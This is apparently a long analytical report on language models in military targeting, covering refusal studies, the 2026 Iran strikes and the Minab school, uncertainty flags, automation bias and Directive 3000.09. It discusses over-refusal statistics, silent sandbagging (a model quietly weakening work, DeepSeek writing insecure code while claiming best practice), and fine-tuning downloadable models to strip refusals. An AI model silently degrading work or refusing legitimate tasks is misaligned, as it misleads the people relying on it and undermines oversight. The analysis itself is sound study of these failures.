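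The best evidence from people under pressure comes from cyber defence, where defenders and attackers also use the same vocabulary. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests from students defending live computer networks in a competition. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2 per cent of the requests. They refused 30.5 per cent of those containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2 per cent of the rest. They refused 43.8 per cent of requests about making a system harder to attack, and none about reading logs.

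The models refused requests that mentioned authorisation more often than those that did not (21.8 per cent against 11.6 per cent). People may mention authorisation mostly when they ask for something sensitive, which would explain part of the gap. But when the researchers reworded the same requests to leave it out, the refusal rate fell to 13.7 per cent. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to treat such statements as suspect because attackers often make false ones.

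A targeting platform could easily run into the same problem. An integrator might tell the model in the platform prompt that all users have authority to plan strikes, and find that it refuses more. Newer models may handle this better, but the integrator still has to test whether the prompt helps. The findings of Xue and colleagues also suggest that developers could add legitimate military requests that closely match the harmful ones to the training data, so that the model learns to tell them apart. General helpful examples, even thousands of them, are a poor substitute for these matched requests.

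### Open refusal and hidden refusal

A refusal rate treats very different responses as the same. Suppose a planner asks the model to compare three weapons for use against the launcher beside the warehouse. The model might refuse openly, saying that it will not make the comparison. It could help partially and explain why, comparing range and accuracy but saying that it has left out the risk to people in the warehouse because the folder doesn't show who is there. It might evade the request by writing three paragraphs about how weapon choice depends on many factors. Or it might silently weaken its work, producing a neat table that omits the most suitable weapon, with no sign that anything is missing.

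Models sometimes announce a refusal and then answer, or do the reverse, so Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged responses by their content in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*. A model may also reinterpret a request as a harmless one without saying so. The researchers gave 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models, and most of the models usually justified their refusals on ethical grounds rather than by citing a policy or a lack of ability.

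A planner in a hurry mostly needs to know whether the model will not do a task or cannot, and has little use for a moral lecture. "I can't provide that comparison" could mean that a file is missing, a filter has blocked the subject, or the model has refused. The planner would upload the file in the first case, call the platform's administrator in the second, and give the work to a colleague in the third. An open refusal should therefore identify the part of the task the model has declined and give the reason in a sentence.

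OpenAI has tried to replace all-or-nothing refusals with partial help. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes training that scores each response for helpfulness, *h*, and safety, *s*, both between 0 and 1, and rewards the model with their product, *h* × *s*. An unsafe response gets no reward however helpful it is, while a safe one can get a high reward by meeting the request or offering a useful alternative. OpenAI used the method in GPT-5, and in the company's tests it made responses safer and more helpful when a request had both legitimate and harmful uses.

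That approach suits the public better than a targeting cell. The safe alternative is usually general guidance without the operational detail a planner needs. This may be one reason GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 Mini did so badly on the veterans' questions. A reply that begins "I can't help with detailed instructions" and then gives general advice contains one of the phrases the program searched for, so the judge could count it as a refusal or a deflection. To make the method work for military users, a developer would have to change the policy behind the safety score so that a legitimate weapons comparison does not count as unsafe.

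Silently weakened work is harder for a planner to spot than vagueness, which wastes time but is usually recognisable. For example, *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes tests in which the security company CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, to write software and added details about the customer that were irrelevant to the task. Without added details, 19 per cent of the code had vulnerabilities. When the prompt mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2 per cent had severe ones. In another test, for a financial institution in Tibet, the model wrote badly insecure payment code and told the user that the code followed best practice.

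Lawfare suspected that CrowdStrike had picked out its most striking results. The concern is fair, because the company tested 121 combinations of added details and some would stand out by chance. The cause of the insecure code is also unknown. CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained the model to write it on purpose, and suggests that it was an unintended side effect of political training. The cause makes no difference to the user, because the code looks finished either way.

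The software around a model can also weaken its work. OpenAI's coding tool Codex sent requests that looked like hacking to a less capable model, at first apparently without telling users. *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on the company's user forum, quotes OpenAI's plan to add notices. Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026) describes the notice and log entry that users could see by April. If a targeting platform switches models like this, it should display the change next to the answer.

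Silent weakening is the worst of these failures for someone who relies on the answer. A planner who gets a vague reply or an open refusal knows that the question is still open, but one who gets a silently weakened comparison may send the wrong weapon forward and has no reason to check. Supervisors don't find out either, because the record shows a completed task. The veterans' study's counting method would also count it as an answer. Once users learn that a model sometimes does this, they have to check all its work, including its warnings about clinics and schools.

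Secretly spoiling a plan is risky even when the planner seems to be preparing a massacre. It might save lives where an open refusal might only send the planner to another tool, but the model sees only a fragment of the work and will sometimes mistake a lawful operation for a crime. It could then sabotage a rescue or the defence of a town, and nobody would know to correct it. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks Claude to avoid "deceptively sandbagging", which means doing worse work while implying that it is the best the model can do. Claude may keep its reasons for declining to itself but should be open that it is not helping. In a weapons workflow it should normally give the reason as well, because the commander may need to know it.

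### The cost of each mistake

Whether a model should refuse a request depends on the probability *p* that it ought to decline, the harm *R* of refusing a legitimate request, and the harm *C* of complying with one it should have declined. The expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *R* from refusing and *p* × *C* from complying, so refusal is the better choice only when *p* is greater than *R* ÷ (*R* + *C*).

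In this example, a medic asks how to treat a blast wound with the supplies at hand, and an officer asks for a draft strike nomination. The inputs below are all assumed values, in arbitrary units of harm.

| | Casualty care | Strike nomination |
|---|---|---|
| *p*, chance that the model should decline (assumed) | 0.1% | 2% |
| *R*, cost of wrongly refusing (assumed) | 10 | 5 |
| *C*, cost of wrongly complying (assumed) | 1 | 100 |
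| Expected cost of refusing every request | 9.99 | 4.9 |
| Expected cost of complying with every request | 0.001 | 2 |
| Refuse only if *p* is above | 91% | 4.8% |

For casualty care, *R* is high because a delay can kill the patient, and *C* is low because someone who lied about being a medic would learn little that is not in a first-aid manual. The model should answer unless it is almost certain that something is wrong. If it is unsure of a dose, it should describe the treatment and say that the dose is uncertain.

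For the strike nomination, *R* is lower because staff can usually write the document themselves, although the launcher will occasionally fire while they are writing it. *C* assumes that an attack on a protected building does 500 units of harm and that later checks by lawyers and commanders stop four in five such attacks. With these numbers, a model that refused everything would do more harm than one that complied with everything, even for the strike nomination.

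A specific warning sign can make declining the better choice. If photographs in the folder suggest that the building is a clinic, and *p* rises to an assumed 30 per cent, drafting the nomination has an expected loss of 30 and declining has one of 3.5. Declining is also better if tired officers approve whatever they receive, because the later checks then stop nothing and *C* rises to 500. Drafting every nomination would then have an expected loss of 10, about twice that of refusing them all.

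Other assumptions would give other results, and some people will object to weighing soldiers' lives against civilians' lives. The model also has to estimate *p* from the text it is given. Still, the comparison supports helping medics readily and watching closely for warning signs in target folders, and it gives little support to refusing a whole subject. The model usually has better choices than the two in the table. It can put the evidence of a clinic at the top of the nomination, or hold the draft until someone has checked the building.

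The figures for *R* also apply only when the user knows the model has refused. If the model silently weakens its answer instead, a medic may give the wrong treatment, which could do far more harm than losing a minute to check the handbook after an open refusal.

### Models that anyone can download

A developer can train these habits into a model but cannot protect them once it publishes the weights. Anyone who downloads the weights can train the model further on their own computers, without the developer's knowledge. FitzGerald and colleagues modified EdgeRunner 20B, and the share of the veterans' questions it answered rose by 66.5 percentage points. Its performance on other military tasks fell by an average of 2 per cent, and by much more when they pushed refusals close to zero.

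A capable customer can therefore change a downloadable model's trained behavior, whether that is refusing or mentioning the clinic. A usage policy may forbid the change, but the developer would have trouble detecting it. Runtime safeguards on the developer's servers don't help either, because the requests never reach them.

Refusals by closed models also have limited effect, because a determined user who is refused help planning an attack can turn to a downloadable model. Campbell and colleagues point out that attackers can do this more freely than defenders whose employers require approved tools. Refusal still has some value, since the substitute may be less capable and takes effort to set up. But needless refusals could push military customers towards altered models that have lost useful cautions along with the unwanted ones.

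A company that alters a downloadable model takes over much of the developer's responsibility for how it behaves. Because the developer's test results are for the original model, the company should test the altered version before installing it in a targeting system. These tests should cover accuracy and whether the model still reports warnings and doubts, as well as refusals.

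## The 2026 strikes on Iran: stating uncertainty when decisions are fast

On 28 February 2026, a day after President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Claude was still the language model in the Maven Smart System. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what they could have managed before Maven, according to CSIS. One of the buildings they hit was an elementary school. The intelligence on it was years out of date, and anonymous sources later said commanders had received warnings about this and bypassed them.

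A model could hardly have prevented that strike by refusing to work on the target list, because an ordinary request to rank or summarise the list would not have looked improper. The staff needed a clear statement that the record was old, and enough time to act on it.

### What AI did on the first day

Officials have said little on the record about which tool did what. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said on 11 March that "advanced AI tools" were cutting work from hours or days to seconds, and that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He named neither Maven nor Claude in the remarks quoted in The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026).

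Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, was more specific the next day at a Palantir conference. According to Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, he said that Maven had identified the unit best placed to strike each target and generated courses of action, including which munitions to use. He was speaking at an event held by Maven's supplier, and the account doesn't separate the language model's work from the rest of the system's.

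Public knowledge of Claude's role comes from anonymous sources. Two told The Washington Post that pairing Maven with Claude had sped up the campaign and turned weeks of battle planning into real-time operations. The Post also reported that Maven suggested targets, supplied coordinates and ranked the targets by importance. The New York Times (2026) described a narrower role for Claude, reporting that it "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers.

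The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* makes a stronger claim, that Claude itself suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. This probably condenses earlier reporting. OODA Loop's *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to U.S. campaign in Iran*, a brief from a security news service, says Maven, with Claude integrated into it, found and ranked those targets. The New York Times account deserves more weight because it distinguishes the two, though a "point of interest" can become a target after a few more steps.

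Several named experts have commented on the campaign, but as outsiders. According to Amnesty International USA, even Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg he did not know whether or how the military had used the company's software to select targets. That fits Judge Lin's finding that the company lacks access to a model once it is delivered.

### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard in the southern town of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, and found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Airwars (2026), which identified victims by name, also recorded at least 157 deaths. Iranian state media reported 182.

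The building had once belonged to the base. Between 2013 and 2016 a fence went up between them, and satellite images reviewed by The New York Times show three public entrances, a painted sports field and blue and pink walls. Air Force Times noted that the school had a website. But people briefed on the military's preliminary investigation told The New York Times in March that the data the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) passed to Central Command still labelled the building a military target, and that officers there used this data to create the coordinates.

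At least one analyst had noticed the change in 2019. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that the analyst recorded it in a digital tool with no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late. In a July letter to Hegseth, Senator Tim Kaine (2026) wrote that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target" despite the analyst's concerns.

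Later reporting suggests that a missing note was only part of the problem. According to Common Dreams, three sources told CNN that senior officers had received messages saying the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that these alerts were part of the platform the Pentagon uses to develop targets. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports that two of the sources said commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

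Nobody has publicly established whether an AI system contributed to the mistake. Officials told The New York Times that investigators had looked into AI models and thought new technology was an unlikely cause. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also cites sources who blamed people. A former senior defense official told the Post that it would be surprising if the site had not already been on a target list, since the United States had planned for a war with Iran for decades.

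Maven may still have carried the school's old record forward if it suggested and ranked the opening targets, even though people had created that record long before. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, notes that media reports citing US officials list over-reliance on AI among the causes, alongside outdated intelligence and ignored warnings. Retired general David Petraeus believes a person made the final call. He is probably right, but a person can still approve a bad recommendation. None of these accounts connects Claude in particular to the school's record.

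The Pentagon's findings might resolve this, but they were still unpublished on 26 November. Lawmakers say an officer from outside Central Command submitted a first version in April, and Central Command has held it since. A US official told Cohen that the findings were delayed by the need to examine failures that went back years and involved several layers of the system.

### One target every 86 seconds

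A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. A cell of 20 people, the size of the one in the Army's Maven exercises, would have about 29 minutes of one person's time per target if nobody slept, or about 14 minutes if they worked 12-hour shifts. In that time, somebody would have to confirm what the target is, choose a weapon, estimate the harm to civilians and get the strike approved.

These numbers only roughly bound how much attention a small cell could give the targets that day. Many of the targets were ready long before. Israel's military says the two countries spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites, and hundreds more locations were added to the target set in the weeks before the attack. The staff was also much larger than 20. The New York Times reports that the DIA and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency have dozens or even hundreds of analysts working at combatant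 commands. But Bowman and Brumfiel (2026) report for NPR that Central Command had only one person assigned to reducing civilian casualties.

Preparing a target in advance gives analysts time to check it properly, but the check goes out of date. Three people familiar with the process told the Post that older targets may not have received fresh vetting because of the operation's speed and scale. Vetting is optional under US doctrine, but a former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it for the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

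If one analyst needs an hour to compare a target's record with a current satellite image, 20 analysts working 12-hour shifts could check 1,000 targets in about four days, and 100 analysts could do it in less than one. The hour is a guess, and some targets would need much longer. Still, the United States and Israel chose when to start this war, and a delay of days would have been short compared with the decades spent planning.

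Commanders could also have held back individual targets without delaying the attack. Waiting for better intelligence on a missile launcher is risky because it may move or fire within minutes, but a building will still be there on the fourth day. A model that helps rank targets should therefore treat old data on a fixed site as a reason to put it later in the queue, unless the commander has explained why that site must be hit at once.

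### What a useful flag contains

An uncertainty flag is useful if the reader can act on it within the time available. It needs to include the claim in doubt, the age and source of the data behind it, any conflicting evidence, and what would resolve the doubt. The right-hand column below shows an invented flag for a record like the one in Minab, based on details that later became public.

| Part of the flag | Too vague to use | Useful |
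|---|---|---|
| Claim in doubt | "Some details may be inaccurate." | "The record calls this building a naval facility." |
| Age and source | "Based on available intelligence." | "The label comes from a DIA entry that relies on images at least seven years old." |
| Conflicting evidence | "Other sources may differ." | "A 2019 analyst's note reports changes at the site, and a public website describes a school there." |
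| What would settle it | "Further review recommended." | "Compare a current satellite image with one from 2013. Look for a dividing wall and separate entrances." |

The claim comes first because a target folder contains dozens of claims, and a warning attached to the whole folder leaves the analyst to guess which one is weak. The last part gives someone a task that addresses the doubt. Without it, a busy officer has to either ignore the flag or drop the target.

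The age of the data is easy to get wrong because the date of a record's last review can be years later than the date of the observation it rests on. If an analyst revalidates a target this month by rereading an old image, the record looks current. The model should give the date of the observation, or state that it cannot find one.

A percentage would be a poor substitute for this detail. A model could be 99 per cent sure that the record lists the building as a "naval facility", and be correct, even though the record is wrong. That figure would falsely reassure an officer who wants to know what is inside the building today, because it covers only the model's reading of the record.

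A model can only report evidence it receives. The 2019 note was in an unconnected tool, and a model on a classified network may have no access to a school's website. It could still write the first, second and fourth parts of the flag from the database record alone. In the third part, it should say that it has not checked other sources, so that nobody takes the lack of a reported conflict as confirmation. The integrator could do more by connecting the missing data. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps could pick out anomalies for a person to review.

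The reports of bypassed alerts raise a harder case. Suppose an officer asks the model to merge several target lists and leave out the re-vetting alerts because they clutter the page. The model can remove the alerts from the individual lines, but it should put a sentence at the top, such as "310 of these 1,000 records have an unresolved re-vetting alert", and attach a list of the 310. The officer may accept that risk, but will know how many records it affects. If the officer wants that sentence deleted too, the model should openly decline that part of the job, as it would decline to leave a clinic out of a nomination.

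### Why people stop reading flags

Even detailed flags can fail if too many of them are false. Suppose 50 of 1,000 target nominations are wrong, and a model flags 80 per cent of the wrong ones and, by mistake, 10 per cent of the right ones. It raises 135 flags, 40 on wrong nominations and 95 on right ones, and misses the other ten wrong nominations.

Now suppose that better intelligence reduces the share of wrong nominations to 1 per cent, while the model stays exactly the same.

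| | 5% wrong | 1% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong nominations | 50 | 10 |
| Flags on wrong nominations | 40 | 8 |
| Flags on right nominations | 95 | 99 |
| Total flags | 135 | 107 |
| Share of flags that are real | 30% | 7% |
| Wrong nominations without a flag | 10 | 2 |

An analyst who follows up a flag finds a real error about three times in ten with the worse list, and about once in 13 with the better one. Most people will start to skim after a dozen checks that find nothing. Better intelligence has made the flags look less reliable, although the model is no worse at detecting errors.

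If *w* is the share of nominations that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong ones that the model flags, and *f* the share of right ones that it flags by mistake, then:

share of flags that are real = *wc* ÷ (*wc* + (1 − *w*)*f*)

When errors are rare, the share of flags that are correct depends mostly on *f*, the share of right nominations that the model wrongly flags. To get back to 30 per cent correct flags with the better list, the model would have to cut *f* from 10 per cent to about 2 per cent. Catching more of the real errors would barely help, because even if the model flagged all ten, only 9 per cent of its flags would be correct.

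Ignoring the flags would still be a mistake. If each flag takes an hour to check, the better list needs 107 hours of work, which 20 people can finish in less than six hours. That work could prevent eight strikes on the wrong place. But each analyst experiences the work as one dull check after another, and nobody sees the strikes it prevents.

Old data makes this worse, because age alone is a poor guide to which records are wrong. Suppose 700 of the 1,000 records rest on observations more than five years old, and those 700 include 45 of the 50 wrong ones. An alert on every old record would catch 90 per cent of the errors, but only about 6 per cent of the alerts would mark a wrong record. The number of alerts the Pentagon's platform raised before the war is not public, so it is unclear whether their volume contributed to the decision to bypass them. If most entries on the list had an alert,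 an officer in a hurry may have seen alerts as a routine feature of the software.

A model could reduce the number of flags by combining age with other evidence. An old record of a bunker in the desert is less worrying than an old record of a building with a new wall and a playground. The model could also sort the flags by how serious the consequences would be if the doubt proved correct, with possible schools and clinics at the top and possible duplicates of an empty hangar at the bottom. Staff with time for only 30 checks could then do the ones most likely to save lives.

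### How well models express doubt

When a well-calibrated model calls claims 80 per cent likely, about 80 per cent of them turn out to be true. Ordinary training works against calibration. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that most tests give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model can only gain by guessing on such tests, so developers who train for high scores on them teach their models to guess.

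The researchers suggest telling the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and deducting *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. With *t* at 90 per cent, a wrong answer loses nine points, so answering raises the score, on average, only when the chance of being right is above 90 per cent.

Figures that OpenAI published with the paper show that an accuracy score can hide a large difference in error rates. On a test of short factual questions, its older o4-mini model got 24 per cent right and 75 per cent wrong, and almost never declined to answer. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22 per cent right but only 26 per cent wrong, because it declined to answer the other 52 per cent. An analyst who has to act on the answers would much prefer the newer model, despite its slightly lower accuracy. Both models date from 2025, and current models can answer far more questions correctly,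 but the scoring problem applies to any test that gives no credit for admitting doubt.

A single answer may not show how unsure a model is, so a platform can ask the same question five times in slightly different words and raise a flag if the answers differ. This takes little compute and needs no access to the model's weights, but it detects only uncertainty that makes the model's answers vary. If all five requests include the same outdated record, the model will probably answer "naval facility" five times, and the agreement will look like confirmation. Software therefore has to check the age of the data separately, by reading the dates in the record.

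### When people approve what they are shown

Because of automation bias, a missing warning matters as much as a false one. Staff who get used to a model's warnings may start to treat an item without one as checked.

A mediocre flagging system can do harm even when every flag helps, because analysts may stop looking closely at unflagged nominations. In the example with 50 wrong nominations, suppose that analysts without flags would catch half, leaving 25. If they follow up every flag and check the unflagged nominations as carefully as before, only five remain. If they follow up every flag but no longer look closely at the rest, 10 remain. With a worse model that flags only 40 per cent of the wrong nominations, that second way of working lets 30 errors reach the commander, five more than without the tool.

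Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task set in a national security context, with advice from a human or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew a lot. The participants were members of the public, so trained officers may behave differently, but if the pattern holds for them, a short introductory course could leave new Maven users more trusting of AI than before.

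The reports from real operations mostly concern time pressure. The Brennan Center writes that media investigations found Israeli forces did not sufficiently corroborate targets that AI had recommended in Gaza, partly because analysts were under immense pressure to approve them quickly. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window in which to review the intelligence on a target. We can't tell from these accounts how much of the problem was trust in the software and how much was haste. The difference matters because training may help people who trust a model too much but won't help those who have no time to read.

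Haste and error also predate AI. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and investigators blamed mistakes by overwhelmed personnel. In 1999 the CIA gave the military wrong data, based partly on old maps, and an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. George Tenet, then the agency's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his workforce was "spread thin". Since the same kind of mistake happened without a language model 27 years before Minab, the mistake at Minab doesn't by itself show that a model was to blame.

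An integrator can measure automation bias in its own platform. During an exercise, it could insert 100 nominations it knows are wrong and show half the analysts a recommendation to approve them, while the other half see no recommendation. If the analysts who see the recommendation approve 35 per cent of these nominations and the others approve 10 per cent, the 25-point difference is the effect of the recommendation. The integrator could then test whether a flag, a short delay or a different screen reduces the difference.

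Exercises can't fully replace feedback from real strikes. Checking whether a model's flags are accurate requires finding out afterwards which targets were wrong, including those it didn't flag. The military does this through a three-stage damage assessment. After Minab, analysts finished the first two stages within a week. By early July, commanders had still not ordered the third, a full review of the satellite imagery and other intelligence, according to three of Cohen's sources. The sources called this delay unprecedented for a noteworthy strike. A US official replied that the separate investigation was meant to supersede the third stage. While the strikes continued, only a handful of officers had access to the interviews with those involved.

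Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI could speed up such errors if it simply copies current military tasks. He thinks whether anyone checks the answer afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine decides. He also said that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them. A buyer could start by asking that the screen not show a target as ready until the date of the underlying observation appears beside it.

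## Directive 3000.09 and the telephone exception: passing a decision to a person

Before the first strikes on Iran, senior officers reportedly received warnings about old intelligence and bypassed them. A referral is harder to bypass than a warning because the work waits until a named person decides. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on human control of weapons, requires something similar for certain weapons, but it probably does not cover a language model that only recommends targets. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon accused the company of wanting to be the one to receive referrals.

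### What the directive requires

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The revised version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), requires engineers to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each shot. Once switched on, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human action, while a semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected.

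Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. Emil Michael, who wrote the memo against Anthropic, is one of the officials who must approve development. A modified weapon needs new approval if changes to its algorithms, targets or operating environment take it outside what the officials approved before.

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review. So are autonomous weapons that defend a base or a crewed ship against very fast or very numerous attacks, if an operator supervises them and they fire at objects, such as incoming missiles, rather than people. Breaking Defense reported that as of 2019 no weapon had been required to go through the review, and that officials can waive most of it for urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an "inadequate response"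 to the ethical and legal risks.

A less famous provision of the directive comes closest to a referral. It requires a weapon to complete an attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If the weapon can't, it must end the attack or get more input from an operator before continuing, even if nothing has broken. A model preparing a target folder could likewise stop or ask a person when the folder no longer matches the assumptions behind the plan.

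### Why a model that recommends can fall outside

The directive excludes "systems that are not weapon systems", and the Pentagon can plausibly put Maven in that category. Maven is software that also handles logistics and budgets, and a language model inside it produces text several steps before anyone fires a weapon.

If the Pentagon instead counted Maven, the aircraft and the bomb as one weapon system, a person would still select the target from the model's list, so the system would be semi-autonomous and would skip the senior review. The directive's design rules would apply, including those requiring clear screens and data sources that staff can audit. But the model could still rank a thousand targets in a day without the three officials considering whether it should.

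Directive 3000.09 applies the Pentagon's ethical principles to AI inside weapons and requires the department's AI office to issue guidance on testing it. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* is therefore too broad when it reports that the directive does not cover the use and testing of AI. The directive does not cover AI that influences an attack from outside the weapon.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes closing the gap by treating the whole chain of targeting software as a weapon system, which would require a new definition. There is a good argument for this, since the software that puts a building on the target list may have more influence on who dies than the guidance system in the bomb. But such a wide definition could also cover a translation tool, and three senior officials can't review every edited prompt. A narrower change would apply the design rules and the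 stop rule to any software that nominates or ranks targets, and reserve senior review for systems that attack without a person's decision. Just Security also favours tighter definitions over a complete rewrite, because people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised".

### Changes under way

President Trump ordered an update to the directive on 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until 3 September, and required a yearly review after that. As of early December, the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version. In March, the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed January 2023 as the date of the latest version.

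The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that the military depends on. Agencies must move to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy, although agency heads can grant waivers of up to a year. A developer that wanted to approve uses by telephone would clearly have trouble complying. OpenAI's right to update its runtime safeguards during an operation also seems hard to reconcile with the policy, since a bad update could block the model's answers. Referring the decision to an officer fits the memorandum much better, because the officer decides whether the work continues without the company's involvement.

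Congress may write some of the directive into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the fiscal 2027 defence authorisation bill on 10 June. The draft keeps the words "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds detail about what a system must have:

- supervision by a human operator, with a way to intervene or stop the system
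- fail-safes that allow manual control
- enough monitoring data for the people in charge
- records of the data and logic behind target selection

The draft would also make the directive's review process a legal requirement and bar AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, though not from nuclear targeting. It urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies and gives much of the testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds. It was still a committee text in July, and the final act may differ. If the act covers software that recommends targets, the requirement to record how the system selected them could matter more than the phrase about judgment, because an investigator can check whether a record exists.

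International rules are further away. The 128 states in the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons decide by consensus, and their review conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to hold two more years of talks. Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed. The agreement does not settle whether any future rules will be binding. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that the states agreed to "elaborate" an instrument because some objected to the word "negotiate".

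Before the delegates began, an expert group had agreed on possible elements of an instrument without settling its legal form, according to a United Nations transcript. Reaching Critical Will reports that in earlier talks one delegation wanted to prohibit weapons that don't allow "meaningful human control" or meet a similar standard. But a treaty about weapons that attack without a person's decision could have the same gap as the directive, since an officer who picks from a model's list has formally made the decision.

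### The telephone call

In a memo of 2 March, Michael accused Anthropic of demanding "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He explained the phrase in a sworn declaration on 24 March, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quotes. He wrote that Anthropic's leaders had said at a negotiating meeting on 4 December 2025 that the Pentagon "would have to call Anthropic in real time" for an exception to one of the company's red lines. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any limit on operational decisions apart from its usage policy.

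The judge's finding and Michael's complaint are compatible. If a commander discovers during an operation that the contract forbids a use, asking for an exception is much like asking for approval. Anthropic's offer was still more flexible than a flat ban, which would have left the commander with no one to ask.

In February The Washington Post reported a defence official's more dramatic version. The official said Michael had asked whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down an intercontinental ballistic missile launched at the United States, and Amodei had replied that the Pentagon could call and the two sides would work it out. Anthropic said this was false and that it had agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defence. If it had already agreed, the Pentagon would not have needed to call. The official spoke for one side of a bitter negotiation, and the passage the court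 quotes from Michael's declaration does not mention a missile.

The red lines were only contract terms, so a phone call could not have changed what the software did. The danger was that a conscientious officer might wait for permission while the missile was in the air.

### Why a company should not receive the referral

An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to reach its target. In that time, the officers trying to track it would also have to find an executive, set up a line approved for secret information, explain the situation and get an answer. Anthropic's Top Secret facility clearance lets the company support classified projects, but the person who answers the telephone may not have a clearance or permission to know about that operation.

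The executive, in San Francisco, would also have to rely entirely on the caller for the facts, and would probably agree to whatever sounded urgent. An officer on duty can look at the radar track or ask the analyst at the next desk.

Even a well-informed executive would lack authority. The White House memorandum defines the chain of command as a "properly designated succession of individuals" who hold authority and direct the forces. A company's staff are not in that chain, so they cannot order a strike or call one off, and a commander who attacked the wrong building could not pass the responsibility to them. If the executive said no, the commander would have to choose between breaking a contract and failing to defend people.

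The company knows more than the Pentagon about where its model fails. It should share that knowledge in writing before an operation and settle any exceptions then. A permanent clause allowing missile defence replaces the telephone call and avoids the delay. A technical support line for faults is also useful, as long as the people on it have no say over what the military does.

### How a referral would work

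In another invented case, a headquarters plans to bomb a warehouse at 04:00 because it has intelligence reports of missile parts inside. The collateral damage estimate is based on the building being empty at night. At 22:00, while updating the target folder, the model finds a drone report from 19:00 of about a dozen people carrying bedding into the warehouse.

The new report contradicts an assumption behind the strike's approval, which gives the model good reason to stop and refer the decision to a person. That decision could change whether the attack happens, and the model has no authority to make it. The model should also refer the decision if the approval record is missing or if it is asked to judge proportionality. If the spelling of a village's name is doubtful, the model only needs to flag the uncertainty, unless a misspelling could direct the strike to another village.

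Triggers have to be narrow enough for the staff to handle every referral. If the model refers 2 per cent of 1,000 nominations a day and an officer spends 15 minutes on each referral, the work takes five hours a day. At 20 per cent it takes 50 hours, which is more than four officers can manage in 12-hour shifts.

The platform should use a duty roster to identify the officer who receives the referral, so that the model does not have to guess. A question about what a building is goes first to the officer responsible for target intelligence, and a legal question goes to the military lawyer. Here the question is whether to proceed despite new evidence of civilians, so it goes to the commander who can approve or cancel the strike, with the lawyer advising. The analyst who asked for the update should be able to follow the referral but not close it. The model should not be allowed to try other officers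 until one agrees.

**What the officer is shown.** The message should fit on one screen and begin with the decision.

| Part of the message | Text |
|---|---|
| Decision | "Should the 04:00 strike on the warehouse go ahead as planned?" |
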